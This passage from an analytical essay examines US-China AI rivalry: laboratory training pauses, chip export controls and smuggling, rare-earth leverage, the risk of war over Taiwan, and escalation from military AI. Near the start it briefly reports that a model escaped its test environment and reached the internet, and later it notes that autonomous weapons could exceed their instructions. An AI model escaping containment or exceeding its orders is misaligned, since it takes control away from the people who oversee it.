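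OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep going. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a 186-page risk report and argued that its own safeguards were good enough to continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Both companies were preparing to go public. *OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks* (Liu, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI's investors were disappointed that its revenue had grown by only 18% in a quarter, far more slowly than Anthropic's.

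The second pause began on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a model escaped its test environment and reached the internet (SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026)). The pause was still in force a week later, and during that week Trump said publicly that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was.

These pauses disprove the claim that competition makes slowing down impossible, but they were small. Two weeks is about a fifteenth of the average seven-month gap between American and Chinese models. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the August pause would affect only later ones. Both pauses also followed serious failures, so they do not show that a company would stop before something went wrong. Outsiders also cannot check why the companies paused. Liu reports that some readers suspected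 marketing, and others wondered whether laboratories would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly.

### Separating commercial from national pressure

The laboratories' support for a coordinated slowdown suggests that they worry a good deal about each other. A company that mainly feared China would gain little from an agreement among American companies, and might lose by it. Amodei wants American companies to slow down together and also wants to keep chips from China, which suggests that competition at home and competition with China both matter. OpenAI said in September that it would work with other frontier laboratories on common standards, with or without government support, and would seek compatible rules abroad.

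On present evidence, competition between companies probably influences when a laboratory trains and releases a model more than rivalry with China does. The rivalry probably has more influence on what the US government is willing to require of laboratories. If so, calmer relations would reduce the risks developers take mainly by making regulation easier to pass. The benefit would be small under a president who doubted that advanced AI was dangerous.

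Investigators could use companies' internal records to check this. They could compare how long each laboratory planned to test a model with how long it actually did, and look at what happened after the plan was made. If laboratories shortened tests after an American competitor's announcement but not after a Chinese one, the pressure would be mostly commercial. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would be good Chinese releases to examine.

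A law that applied equally to every American developer would provide another test. A company that feared only its American competitors should find such a law easier to accept, because none of them could gain by ignoring it, while one that feared China should object until Chinese developers faced similar limits. If a company still objected after that, fear of China was probably never its main reason.

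The diplomacy of 2026 is a rougher test. If fear of China determined how fast laboratories moved, they should have allowed more time for testing as relations improved. The slowdowns OpenAI announced had more immediate causes. The first came after the attack on Hugging Face, and the second began four days before the September summit, after a model had got out onto the internet.

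## Whether chip export controls lower or raise the danger

Export controls are the United States' main tool for extending its lead over China and one of China's main grievances. In the Oxford race model, they would reduce the danger only if they increased the American lead by a larger proportion than they increased enmity.

### What the rules cover

A Chinese company that wants compute can buy foreign chips, buy Chinese chips made with foreign machines, or rent chips located outside China. The United States now restricts all three. It began restricting chip-making machines in 2019 and AI chips in 2022, and tightened the chip rules in each of the next three years, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank.

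| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department starts restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China |
| January 2025 | President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule sets out a licensing system for chip sales worldwide |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| December 2025 | The administration says it will allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China |
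| 15 January 2026 | Officials begin to judge applications to sell H200s case by case |
| 19 November 2026 | The remote-access rule takes effect and formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule |

According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the H200 is the most powerful AI chip that Washington has ever approved for China. Officials used to refuse licences by default, but under the January rule (Federal Register, 2026) they consider each application on its merits if it meets several conditions. An independent American laboratory must test the chips. The seller may ship to China no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers, and the exports must not delay deliveries to those customers. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

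These conditions did not stop a company in Shanghai from renting Nvidia servers in Malaysia, because the chips never entered China. The November rule deals with such rentals. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre providing a large amount of compute to Chinese companies. The rule applies anywhere in the world, and also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo.

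The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. About 570 chips at the performance limit in the January rule would reach it. OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips of an older type to train GPT-4, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. Without a licence, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough compute abroad for a modest service, but not enough to train a frontier model. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work among linked data centres.

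The same rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

Two exemptions weaken the rule. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese companies can still use overseas compute for content recommendation systems and can still rent capacity inside the United States.

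### How controls could make AI safer

Supporters of controls expect that with fewer chips, Chinese companies will train smaller models and run fewer experiments. They expect the American lead to grow as a result, and American developers could use part of that lead to work on safety. Anthropic expects democracies to have a commanding lead by 2028 if Washington further restricts China's access to compute, and China to be competitive near the frontier if it does not.

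The last step in the argument is the weakest, because nobody has to use a longer lead for safety. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, praised the November rule for helping to "protect America's lead in the AI race" but did not mention slowing down.

Controls might also hold back China's military AI. This is plausible for abilities that depend on the best models, such as finding new flaws in software, but less plausible for sorting drone footage, which needs far less compute. Beijing can also give its armed forces priority for scarce chips, so a shortage would probably hurt commercial laboratories before it hurt the military.

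A third benefit would be bargaining power, since Washington could relax the controls in return for Chinese concessions. It has already done this once, to obtain minerals. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume sales of Nvidia chips to get China's shipments of rare earths and magnets moving again. Trading chips for safety promises would be harder, because caution in developing AI is harder to measure than shipments of magnets.

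### How controls could make AI more dangerous

Critics of the controls argue that Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back, which makes Chinese officials more inclined to treat American safety proposals as containment. It also leads the government to tell companies to buy Chinese chips, even inferior ones. As those companies stop relying on Nvidia, critics say, China has less to lose from a breakdown in relations and the United States has less leverage over it.

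The argument about dependence has some merit. While Chinese laboratories need American chips, Beijing has a reason to avoid a crisis that would cut them off. But once Washington cuts off the supply, it can no longer use that threat to restrain Beijing.

On this reasoning, renting out chips preserves more leverage than selling them. A data centre operator can end a rental contract in a day, whereas a chip sold to Shanghai would keep working even if relations collapsed. American policy partly does the opposite, allowing H200 sales to China while restricting rentals in Malaysia. Supporters of this policy can answer that rented chips may be more powerful than any chip China is allowed to buy. Letting Chinese companies rent chips inside the United States preserves the leverage and makes it easier to see who is using them.

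### What has happened to Chinese compute

The evidence that China is short of compute is strong. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* brings together several estimates.

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Location of AI compute added since 2022 | 72% in the United States, about 10% in China |
| Compute smuggled to China through 2025 | Equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips |
| Huawei's output of AI compute in 2026 | Less than 4% of Nvidia's |
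| Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre |

China's 10% includes chips it makes itself. Counting by owner, Epoch AI found that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and that their share had fallen over time.

Chinese developers would have bought fewer chips than American ones even without export controls, because they have less money. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, the China analyst Kyle Chan blamed both the controls and the lack of money for the difference. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

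Smuggling has made the controls much less effective. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China has smuggled in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of all its compute. The range around this estimate is wide because it comes from simulations based on indictments and press investigations, which had to allow for undiscovered smuggling. Trade records also suggest smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

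The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit trade. American officials suspect it of passing chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned days before the November rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The scandal helps explain why Washington acted just before a summit.

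### Have the controls helped Chinese chipmakers?

Restricting foreign chips gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, but restricting machines and parts limits how many chips Huawei can make. So far the limits on supply have mattered more. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could be about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

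Other estimates of Chinese production are also very low. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, told Congress in June that Huawei would make about 1% to 2% as much advanced AI compute as the United States in 2026. His figure came from the Institute for Progress, which supports tight controls, but it is close to Epoch AI's.

Chinese developers also face a software problem. Programs written for Nvidia chips don't run easily on Huawei's, and Epoch AI describes the Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's software as unstable and poorly documented. It expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, though they can use Chinese chips at a higher cost. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. This delay is more direct evidence that the controls slow Chinese developers than any comparison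 of national totals.

Loosening the chip rules has not revived Chinese demand for American chips. In 2025 Washington allowed sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China, but Chinese regulators then banned companies from buying it, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). On 20 November 2026, Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for the H200 and said China was trying to build its own chip industry, though he thought it was probably many years behind, AsiaOne reported.

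Washington had approved purchases of as many as 750,000 H200 chips. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, with more memory, so the compute China left unbought exceeded Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled through 2025. Even allowing for Washington's conditions, selling more chips now seems unlikely to end China's push for independence, though critics of the controls might hope it would. Earlier controls may have caused that push, but it no longer depends on the latest rule.

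### Has less compute meant a longer American lead?

The United States has about seven times as much recent compute as China, but its models have led China's by an average of only seven months. Chinese companies may have stayed close partly by using efficient methods and training on American models, and some also had chips they bought before the controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips by mid-2022.

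Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls. If Chinese laboratories had been able to buy chips freely, it might have been three months instead of seven, or it might have been about the same, because they also lacked money.

The remote-access rule could have a noticeable effect. Stan reported that IFP had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from the overseas source the rule now restricts. If China lost all of it, Chinese companies would have to increase their remaining compute by about 50% to recover. If their compute doubled every year, a rate assumed here for illustration, that would take about seven months, which happens to be the average gap between the two countries' models.

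The true delay would probably be shorter. Companies can apply for licences, move work to data centres in the United States, buy H200s after all or turn to smugglers. Developers can also improve their methods while they wait, so a delay in getting compute need not delay better models by as much. But the Commerce Department has made evasion riskier. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists import restrictions and new licence rules among the penalties for countries that tolerate evasion.

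### China's answer: rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which are used in powerful magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines most of the world's supply and has used export licences to press the United States, much as Washington has used chip controls against China.

Beijing introduced controls on some rare earths in April 2025, during a tariff dispute, and greatly expanded them that October. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, it paused the expansion for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The original controls stayed in force, and exporters still need a separate licence for each sale of the seven rare earths they cover, including two that are important for magnets, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce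 Now Expires January 10* (2026).

The pressure has influenced American policy. Lutnick linked chip sales to rare earths, and Stan describes an unwritten bargain in which Washington avoided new technology restrictions and China kept supplying critical minerals. Trump suggested in November that Lutnick might have delayed action on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reported.

Critics of controls value this shared dependence. It seems to have made both governments more cautious for about a year, but supporters of controls can reasonably count that year as a loss, because a route that Chinese developers were using to rent American chips stayed open.

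The November rule tested the bargain. Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire on 27 November. Instead, eight days after Washington issued the rule, China extended the suspension to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A Chinese trade researcher called this "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

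Beijing may have had less generous reasons. The new date roughly matches that of the wider trade truce, so Beijing may simply have wanted to decide on both at the same time. It may also be retaliating quietly. American officials were already complaining that magnets were arriving too slowly, and a licensing office can slow shipments further without announcing it.

### Have controls stopped the two governments from talking?

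China's foreign ministry called the November rule economic coercion and said it broke the understandings between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for consultation.

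Two days later, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen as planned. The rule took effect the same day, and the two leaders still reached an agreement on military AI. The Treasury had helped write the rule, according to the Commerce Department's export bureau (BIS, 2026), even though its head, Bessent, was also preparing the AI talks with China.

The two governments have also talked at other times while controls were in force. They held the Geneva talks in May 2024, after Washington had tightened the chip rules, and agreed later that year on human control of nuclear weapons. In September 2026, their teams discussed AI during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. China has not broken off AI talks over chips the way it broke off climate talks over Taiwan.

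Chip controls have not prevented dialogue, though China's complaints about them in Geneva suggest that the controls may have made the talks there less useful. The two governments did not agree to a new formal dialogue until May 2026. A change of US president and a tariff war also came between the Geneva talks and that agreement, so it would be wrong to blame the delay on the controls alone. At most, the record supports the claim that Beijing will talk about AI despite the controls when it has its own reasons to.

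The Shenzhen meeting is also an early and fairly easy test. Existing data centres do not need licences until February, so Chinese companies had lost little compute when the presidents met. Beijing had a tariff deal to protect, with another Trump–Xi meeting due in Miami in mid-December. It could react more strongly once Chinese laboratories run short of compute.

### What would settle the question

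The February deadline allows a better test of the controls than comparing the United States with China, because some Chinese developers rent much more compute abroad than others. If rented chips matter, the developers that depended on them should release fewer or weaker new models in 2027 than Chinese rivals with their own chips. If both groups progress at the same speed, the rule was either easy to evade or restricted something less important than its supporters thought.

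To judge whether a longer lead had made AI safer, researchers would need to see how American laboratories used it. If the gap grew from seven months to twelve but the laboratories tested each model for no longer than before, the controls would have brought commercial and military advantages but no extra caution. To show that the controls had slowed China's military, researchers would need Chinese procurement records or intelligence on how its armed forces use AI.

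Washington could best test the claim that controls drive China towards its own chips by dropping the H200's revenue-sharing and testing requirements for a trial period. A surge of orders would show that American rules had been stopping Chinese companies that still wanted to depend on Nvidia, while continued refusal would show that Beijing had decided to do without American chips even when it could have them.

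The effect on safety talks should be easier to observe. The pauses on China's mineral controls end on 10 and 27 January, shortly before the licensing deadline. If Beijing cancels an AI meeting or stops answering the incident channel over the chip rule, critics will have the clear example they now lack. If the technical work continues during the dispute over chips and minerals, the two governments will have shown that they can keep safety separate from trade.

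## Taiwan, chip supply and the timing of a war

Most of the advanced chips that the US keeps from China are made in Taiwan. A war there could therefore affect how much compute each country has more than any export rule could.

The dispute over Taiwan dates from 1949, when China's government moved to the island after losing a civil war to the Communists. Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, but the island has its own army, currency and elected government. The United States has had diplomatic relations with Beijing instead of Taipei since 1979, but it sells Taiwan weapons and has traditionally not said whether it would fight for the island.

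*The Next Taiwan Crisis Won't Be Like the Last*, a Council on Foreign Relations report by Stares and Sacks, says that Xi still prefers peaceful unification. But he has told his armed forces to be able to take Taiwan by 2027, and has called unification necessary for a national revival due by 2049. Support for unification in Taiwan has fallen, partly because of Beijing's crackdown in Hong Kong.

### Who makes the chips

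Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies, including Nvidia, design. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* puts its share of the world's contract chipmaking revenue at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 5% for SMIC, its largest Chinese competitor. That market includes many simple chips. TSMC's share of the most advanced processors is usually given as more than 90%, an estimate the US Commerce Department made in April 2024 (News Made Clear's *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world's chips* (2026)). Competition has grown since then. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did (TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026)).

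More than 90% of TSMC's capacity is in Taiwan, by an undated SemiAnalysis estimate. Its first Arizona factory makes 4-nanometre chips, the generation Nvidia uses for its Blackwell processors, with as few defects as its Taiwanese factories (SemiWiki). A second Arizona factory is built and should start making 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027 (Focus Taiwan). TSMC expects the finished Arizona site to have about 30% of the company's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*).

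Even chips made in Arizona depend on Taiwan. An AI processor has to be joined to its memory in a step called advanced packaging. According to an early 2026 analysis in the online magazine Domino Theory, most Arizona chips go to Taiwan for this step and will probably continue to for several years.

### The situation in late 2026

China flew fewer military missions near Taiwan in 2026 than in 2025, but the number rose towards the end of the year. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) reports 294 flights in November, based on Taiwanese defence ministry figures. This was the most in any month of 2026 but 27% fewer than in November 2025. There were 49 flights on 2 November, but the average fell to four a day in the week of the Shenzhen summit. China announced no named exercise, and *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t* (Yang, 2026) concludes that the autumn's activity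 in the western Pacific was probably several overlapping operations.

Zhang (2026) reported in *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low* that Beijing halved its air missions near Taiwan in the first half of the year while increasing coast guard patrols. Since June these have included permanent patrols east of the island, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The institute also reported in August that Chinese customs was holding up germanium- and quartz-based materials bound for Taiwan, delaying Taiwanese chip equipment makers by months.

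On 28 November 2026 the governing Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing considers separatist, won ten of Taiwan's 22 top local offices, up from five in 2022. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, thinks this makes the party more likely to win the 2028 national elections. Beijing could take such a victory as a sign that peaceful unification is becoming less likely.

### How likely is a war?

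American intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that China had no fixed timetable for an invasion of Taiwan (Project Muninn's *Recent PLA Military Activity* (2026)). Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?* cites the analyst Amanda Hsiao, who argued in March that Xi's purge of senior officers had effectively ruled out an invasion for at least two years. It also cites the Economist Intelligence Unit, which in May called a deliberate invasion unlikely, mainly because the United States would probably intervene.

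Forecasting sites estimate the risk. The Sharp Take's *Will China Invade Taiwan?* (2026) gives odds from Polymarket, where traders bet real money. Polymarket's *Will China blockade Taiwan by in 2026?* covers a blockade, though traders had bet only about $22,600 on it. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2027, will Taiwan publicly accuse the People's Republic* (2026) concerns the Pratas Islands, a lightly defended Taiwanese outpost. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites forecasts for later years from Manifold, where people bet play money. The essay is undated, but it gives Xi's age as 72, so it was written between June 2025 and June 2026.

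| Event | Chance | Date of forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion by the end of 2026 | 7.5% | Late April 2026 | The Sharp Take |
| Blockade by the end of 2026 | 7% | Undated | Polymarket |
| Taiwan accuses China of landing forces on Pratas before 2027 | 23% | 2026, month not given | Good Judgment Open |
| Invasion by the end of 2027 | 22% | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* |
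| Invasion before 2030 | 37% | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* |

China had not invaded by early December, so the forecasts for 2026 have almost expired, and the later ones should come down a little. If 2026 accounted for 7.5 points of the 22%, getting through the year without an invasion leaves about a 16% chance of one in 2027 and about a 32% chance of one from 2027 to 2029. These estimates are rough because they combine markets with different traders.

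The true chance for 2027 is probably lower than 22%. The essay's author thinks that figure is a bit high and has bet against it, and the specialists' judgements also suggest a lower one. But a blockade or the seizure of a small island could also disrupt chip supplies, and the author doubts the Manifold figures include these events.

### Does dependence on Taiwan's chips prevent war?

In 2000 the journalist Craig Addison argued that Taiwan had a "silicon shield" because the United States, Japan and Europe needed its electronics too much to let China cut off the supply. A second version of the argument is that China would not attack because it needs the chips itself.

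It is hard to test whether the silicon shield makes the United States more likely to defend Taiwan, because the United States had other reasons to do so long before it needed the island's chips. Stares and Sacks recall that the Eisenhower administration drew up plans to strike China with nuclear weapons over Taiwan in the 1950s, decades before TSMC was founded in 1987. Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, now says that American support never rested on semiconductors, although Domino Theory cites polls in which most Taiwanese people say that moving production abroad weakens the shield.

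If American dependence on Taiwan's chips helps deter a war, the Arizona factories could make one more likely by making Taiwan's loss more bearable for Washington. American officials argue instead that closer industrial ties give the United States more to protect. The factories' effect should be small for now, because the United States still relies on Taiwan for most of its advanced chips and for packaging. It could grow around the end of the decade if the Arizona factories can make and package a large share of the chips American companies need.

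China's dependence on Taiwanese chips now looks like a weaker deterrent to war. Export controls already stop China from buying the newest chips legally, and it has bought few of the H200s it is allowed. If a war destroyed Taiwan's chip factories, China would lose less of its planned AI development than it would have in 2021. It would still lose some, because smuggled Nvidia chips make up roughly a third of its compute and TSMC makes Nvidia's processors.

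China would have much more to lose than AI chips. Stares and Sacks cite an estimate that a war would cut world output by up to $10 trillion, or 10%, and China is one of the largest trading nations. Export controls have therefore weakened only a small part of what deters Beijing. Fear of fighting the United States probably matters more, as the Economist Intelligence Unit's judgement suggests.

### Could fear of falling behind bring a war forward?

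Domino Theory describes the more worrying possibility that Chinese leaders will expect Taiwan to become harder to take each year, if AI increasingly decides military strength and China cannot get enough compute. They would then have a reason to act while the military balance was still uncertain.

Capturing TSMC's factories would be a poor way for China to catch up, because they need foreign engineers, parts and software updates, all of which would stop when fighting began. In 2022 a Chinese economist, Chen Wenling, publicly suggested seizing TSMC if the West imposed sanctions.

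Destroying Taiwan's chip factories would hurt America more than China, but it might not put China ahead. Huawei makes less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia. Suppose a war cut Nvidia's production by 90% and left Huawei's untouched. Nvidia would still make at least two and a half times as much as Huawei, and American companies would keep the data centres they had already built. But if nobody outside Taiwan could package the surviving chips, Nvidia's usable output might fall almost to zero for a time.

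China's behaviour in 2026 gives little sign of such a plan. Its leaders' reluctance to buy American chips suggests that they expect a long contest. Chinese military flights near Taiwan fell in a year when TSMC was expanding in Arizona, and they were unusually few in the week that Washington's rule on rented chips took effect. This is some evidence against Domino Theory's argument that China increases military pressure as the shield weakens. But flights are an imperfect guide to intentions, and coast guard patrols increased.

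The danger would grow if Chinese leaders believed that superintelligence was near and that America would build it first. They might then attack Taiwan's factories for the same reason that supporters of MAIM expect them to attack data centres. American leaders might destroy the factories themselves if they thought China was about to gain control of TSMC.

### A war for other reasons

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China might attack Taiwan before either the US or Chinese government takes superintelligence seriously. Xi might want to unify the country in his lifetime, or to act before slower growth and an ageing population weaken China. Many AI forecasts leave this possibility out, or include a war only as a response to AI.

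The essay assumes that superintelligence may not arrive until the 2030s, and says its argument should carry less weight for anyone who confidently expects it sooner. The rapid progress of 2026 makes that condition more important. The US and Chinese governments have also agreed to hold AI talks and set up an incident channel, so if a war began in 2027, both would already be treating AI as a question of national power, whatever started the fighting.

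Stares and Sacks think a war could also start in the South China Sea. If Chinese and Philippine ships clashed there, China might decide to settle all its claims in the sea at once and attack an island that Taiwan holds. The United States would then have a strong incentive to move its aircraft and ships out of reach of Chinese missiles, perhaps before the president had decided whether to fight. Chinese planners would probably take this as preparation for an attack and might strike first.

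Calmer relations could help most here. A summit cannot remove China's claim to Taiwan, but a Chinese leader who does not expect an attack has less reason to assume that American ships leaving port are about to launch one.

### What would happen to AI?

The table sets out four cases, mostly following the essay's reasoning.

| Event | Chips for the United States | Chips for China | Effect on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
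| Ship inspections lasting weeks | Late deliveries | Little change | A short delay and higher prices |
| Long blockade | Almost no new supply from Taiwan | Domestic chips, with fewer foreign ones | Slower progress in both countries |
| War that destroys TSMC's factories in Taiwan | Arizona and Intel | Domestic chips, if the factories survive | Slower progress, perhaps for years |
| Settlement that gives China access to TSMC | Supply resumes | Much better supply | A smaller American lead |

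A long blockade could stop Taiwan's chip factories without an attack on them, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. China has already practised attacks on mock gas terminals. Once a blockade was in place, China could offer to reopen the sea lanes in return for looser chip controls. The essay warns that an American government that did not take advanced AI seriously might accept the deal, or even welcome it as a new market for American companies.

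Estimates of the damage from losing TSMC vary widely. In one that the essay cites, other companies catch up with TSMC in 20 months. In another, world production of microprocessors falls to the levels of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Intel's and Samsung's progress makes the technical gap look smaller, but replacing TSMC's volume is a bigger problem. If TSMC's revenue is split among its factories in proportion to capacity, those in Taiwan earn about two-thirds of the world's contract chipmaking revenue. Samsung earns 6%, so it would have to grow more than tenfold to replace them. Many of Samsung's factories are in South Korea, which Stares and Sacks think could be drawn into the war.

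AI would keep improving even if compute stopped growing for 20 months, because developers would still find better methods. If half of all progress comes from extra compute and half from better methods, and methods kept improving at the same rate, developers would lose about ten months of progress. The loss could be larger, because researchers need compute to test new methods and a deep recession would reduce the money for data centres. American technology companies were expected to invest about $600 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, and investors might not provide that much during a war.

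The armed forces would probably get priority for the remaining chips. The Pentagon already has contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and American companies are supplying AI-guided weapons and software to Taiwan. Commanders who needed a better targeting system within days would be reluctant to wait a month for safety tests.

Talks on AI safety would be unlikely to survive a war over Taiwan. China broke off climate talks in 2022 over a far smaller provocation, a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives. The governments might keep a crisis line open, but they would be very unlikely to let each other's engineers examine their models. The essay predicts that if leaders came to see AI as decisive during the fighting, there would be attacks on chip factories and data centres, secret crash programmes and little room for safety research.

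### Slower AI in a more dangerous world

A war over Taiwan might slow AI more than any agreement the US and China are likely to sign. Someone who fears misaligned superintelligence above everything else might see that as a benefit.

But delay helps only if people use it to make AI safer. In a war, governments would spend much of that time on weapons, and American and Chinese researchers would stop sharing what they learned. Researchers would also keep finding better methods while chips were scarce. When the supply recovered, developers could apply several years of improvements at once, which would leave them less time to study each new generation of models.

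The earlier example had three independent dangers, with chances of 5%, 2% and 2%. Suppose the 5% danger is misaligned AI and the delay cuts it to 4%, while the war doubles each of the others to 4%. The total chance of disaster then rises from 8.8% to 11.5%, before counting anyone killed in the war itself. The delay would have to cut the danger from misaligned AI to about 1% to bring the total back to 8.8%.

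## Military AI and escalation between the two powers

A war over Taiwan could begin without either government deciding to fight one. American and Chinese forces operate close together in the western Pacific, and both increasingly use software to judge what the other is doing. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists analysing intelligence, recommending targets, advising commanders and steering uncrewed vehicles among the main uses of military AI. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had gone from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran.

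### Less time to decide

Software can detect an attack, choose a response and start it before an officer has read the first alert. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University worries that one country's automated cyber defences might respond to suspicious activity on its networks, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone had worked out what happened. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had ordered the interference.

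AI can also give leaders more time. Suppose a missile will land in 25 minutes and analysts need 10 minutes to confirm the launch. Software that confirms it in one minute leaves a president 24 minutes to think instead of 15.

Whether the president gets those extra minutes depends on procedures the armed forces chose long before a crisis. A government that expects a surprise attack may use the saved time to fire back sooner, or let the software respond by itself. One that expects no attack can adopt slower procedures, so calmer relations help partly by influencing these choices before a crisis starts.

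### Too much trust in machine advice

People tend to stop checking a system that has been right many times. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He also knew the system was new. He might have found it harder to doubt a system that had given correct warnings for years.

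How much a leader should believe an alarm also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose that a warning system detects 90% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of days without one (these numbers are invented). A second system, equally accurate and independent of the first, then finds nothing.

| Chance of an attack that day, before any alarm | After the alarm | After the second system finds nothing |
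|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (calm relations) | 8% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 (a severe crisis) | 91% | 50% |

The same alarm from the same machine is probably false in calm times but probably true in a crisis. The 91% is too high, though, if the leader overestimates the chance of an attack. The last column shows why time matters so much in a crisis. A leader who has to act before the second system reports will be nearly sure of an attack, when that report would have lowered the probability to about 50%.

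### Unclear signals from uncrewed systems

A government that sends a destroyer into disputed waters puts several hundred sailors at risk, so its rival can see that it is serious. A drone is harder to interpret because it has no crew. The rival may wrongly conclude that the government is not serious, or shoot the drone down in the mistaken belief that there will be no retaliation.

An autonomous system may also do something that nobody ordered. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, Jiang's co-author, warns that it could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under an intruder's control. The affected country might not be able to tell whether the action was accidental or ordered.

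Drones make crises safer in one respect, because governments forgive the loss of a machine more easily than the loss of a crew. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump approved strikes and then called them off, saying the likely deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

The state of relations probably matters more for accidental escalation than for any other part of military AI. A drone that strays into a rival's airspace, as an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace in 1962, looks more like a provocation when relations are bad. A government on good terms with its rival also loses less by admitting that its equipment malfunctioned.

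### Fear for the nuclear force

AI might weaken nuclear deterrence by combining satellite images, sonar and intercepted signals to find missile launchers and submarines that used to be safe because nobody could track them all.

A country would need to be extraordinarily good at finding and destroying hidden launchers to disarm a rival. Suppose the rival has 100. If the attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, ten survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all is about 1 in 38,000. At 99%, one survives on average, and the chance of destroying them all is 37%. These figures assume that each launcher's fate is independent of the others. If the attacker relies on a single AI system that either works against every launcher or fails against most of them, the chance of destroying them all in the 90% case is higher than 1 in 38,000.

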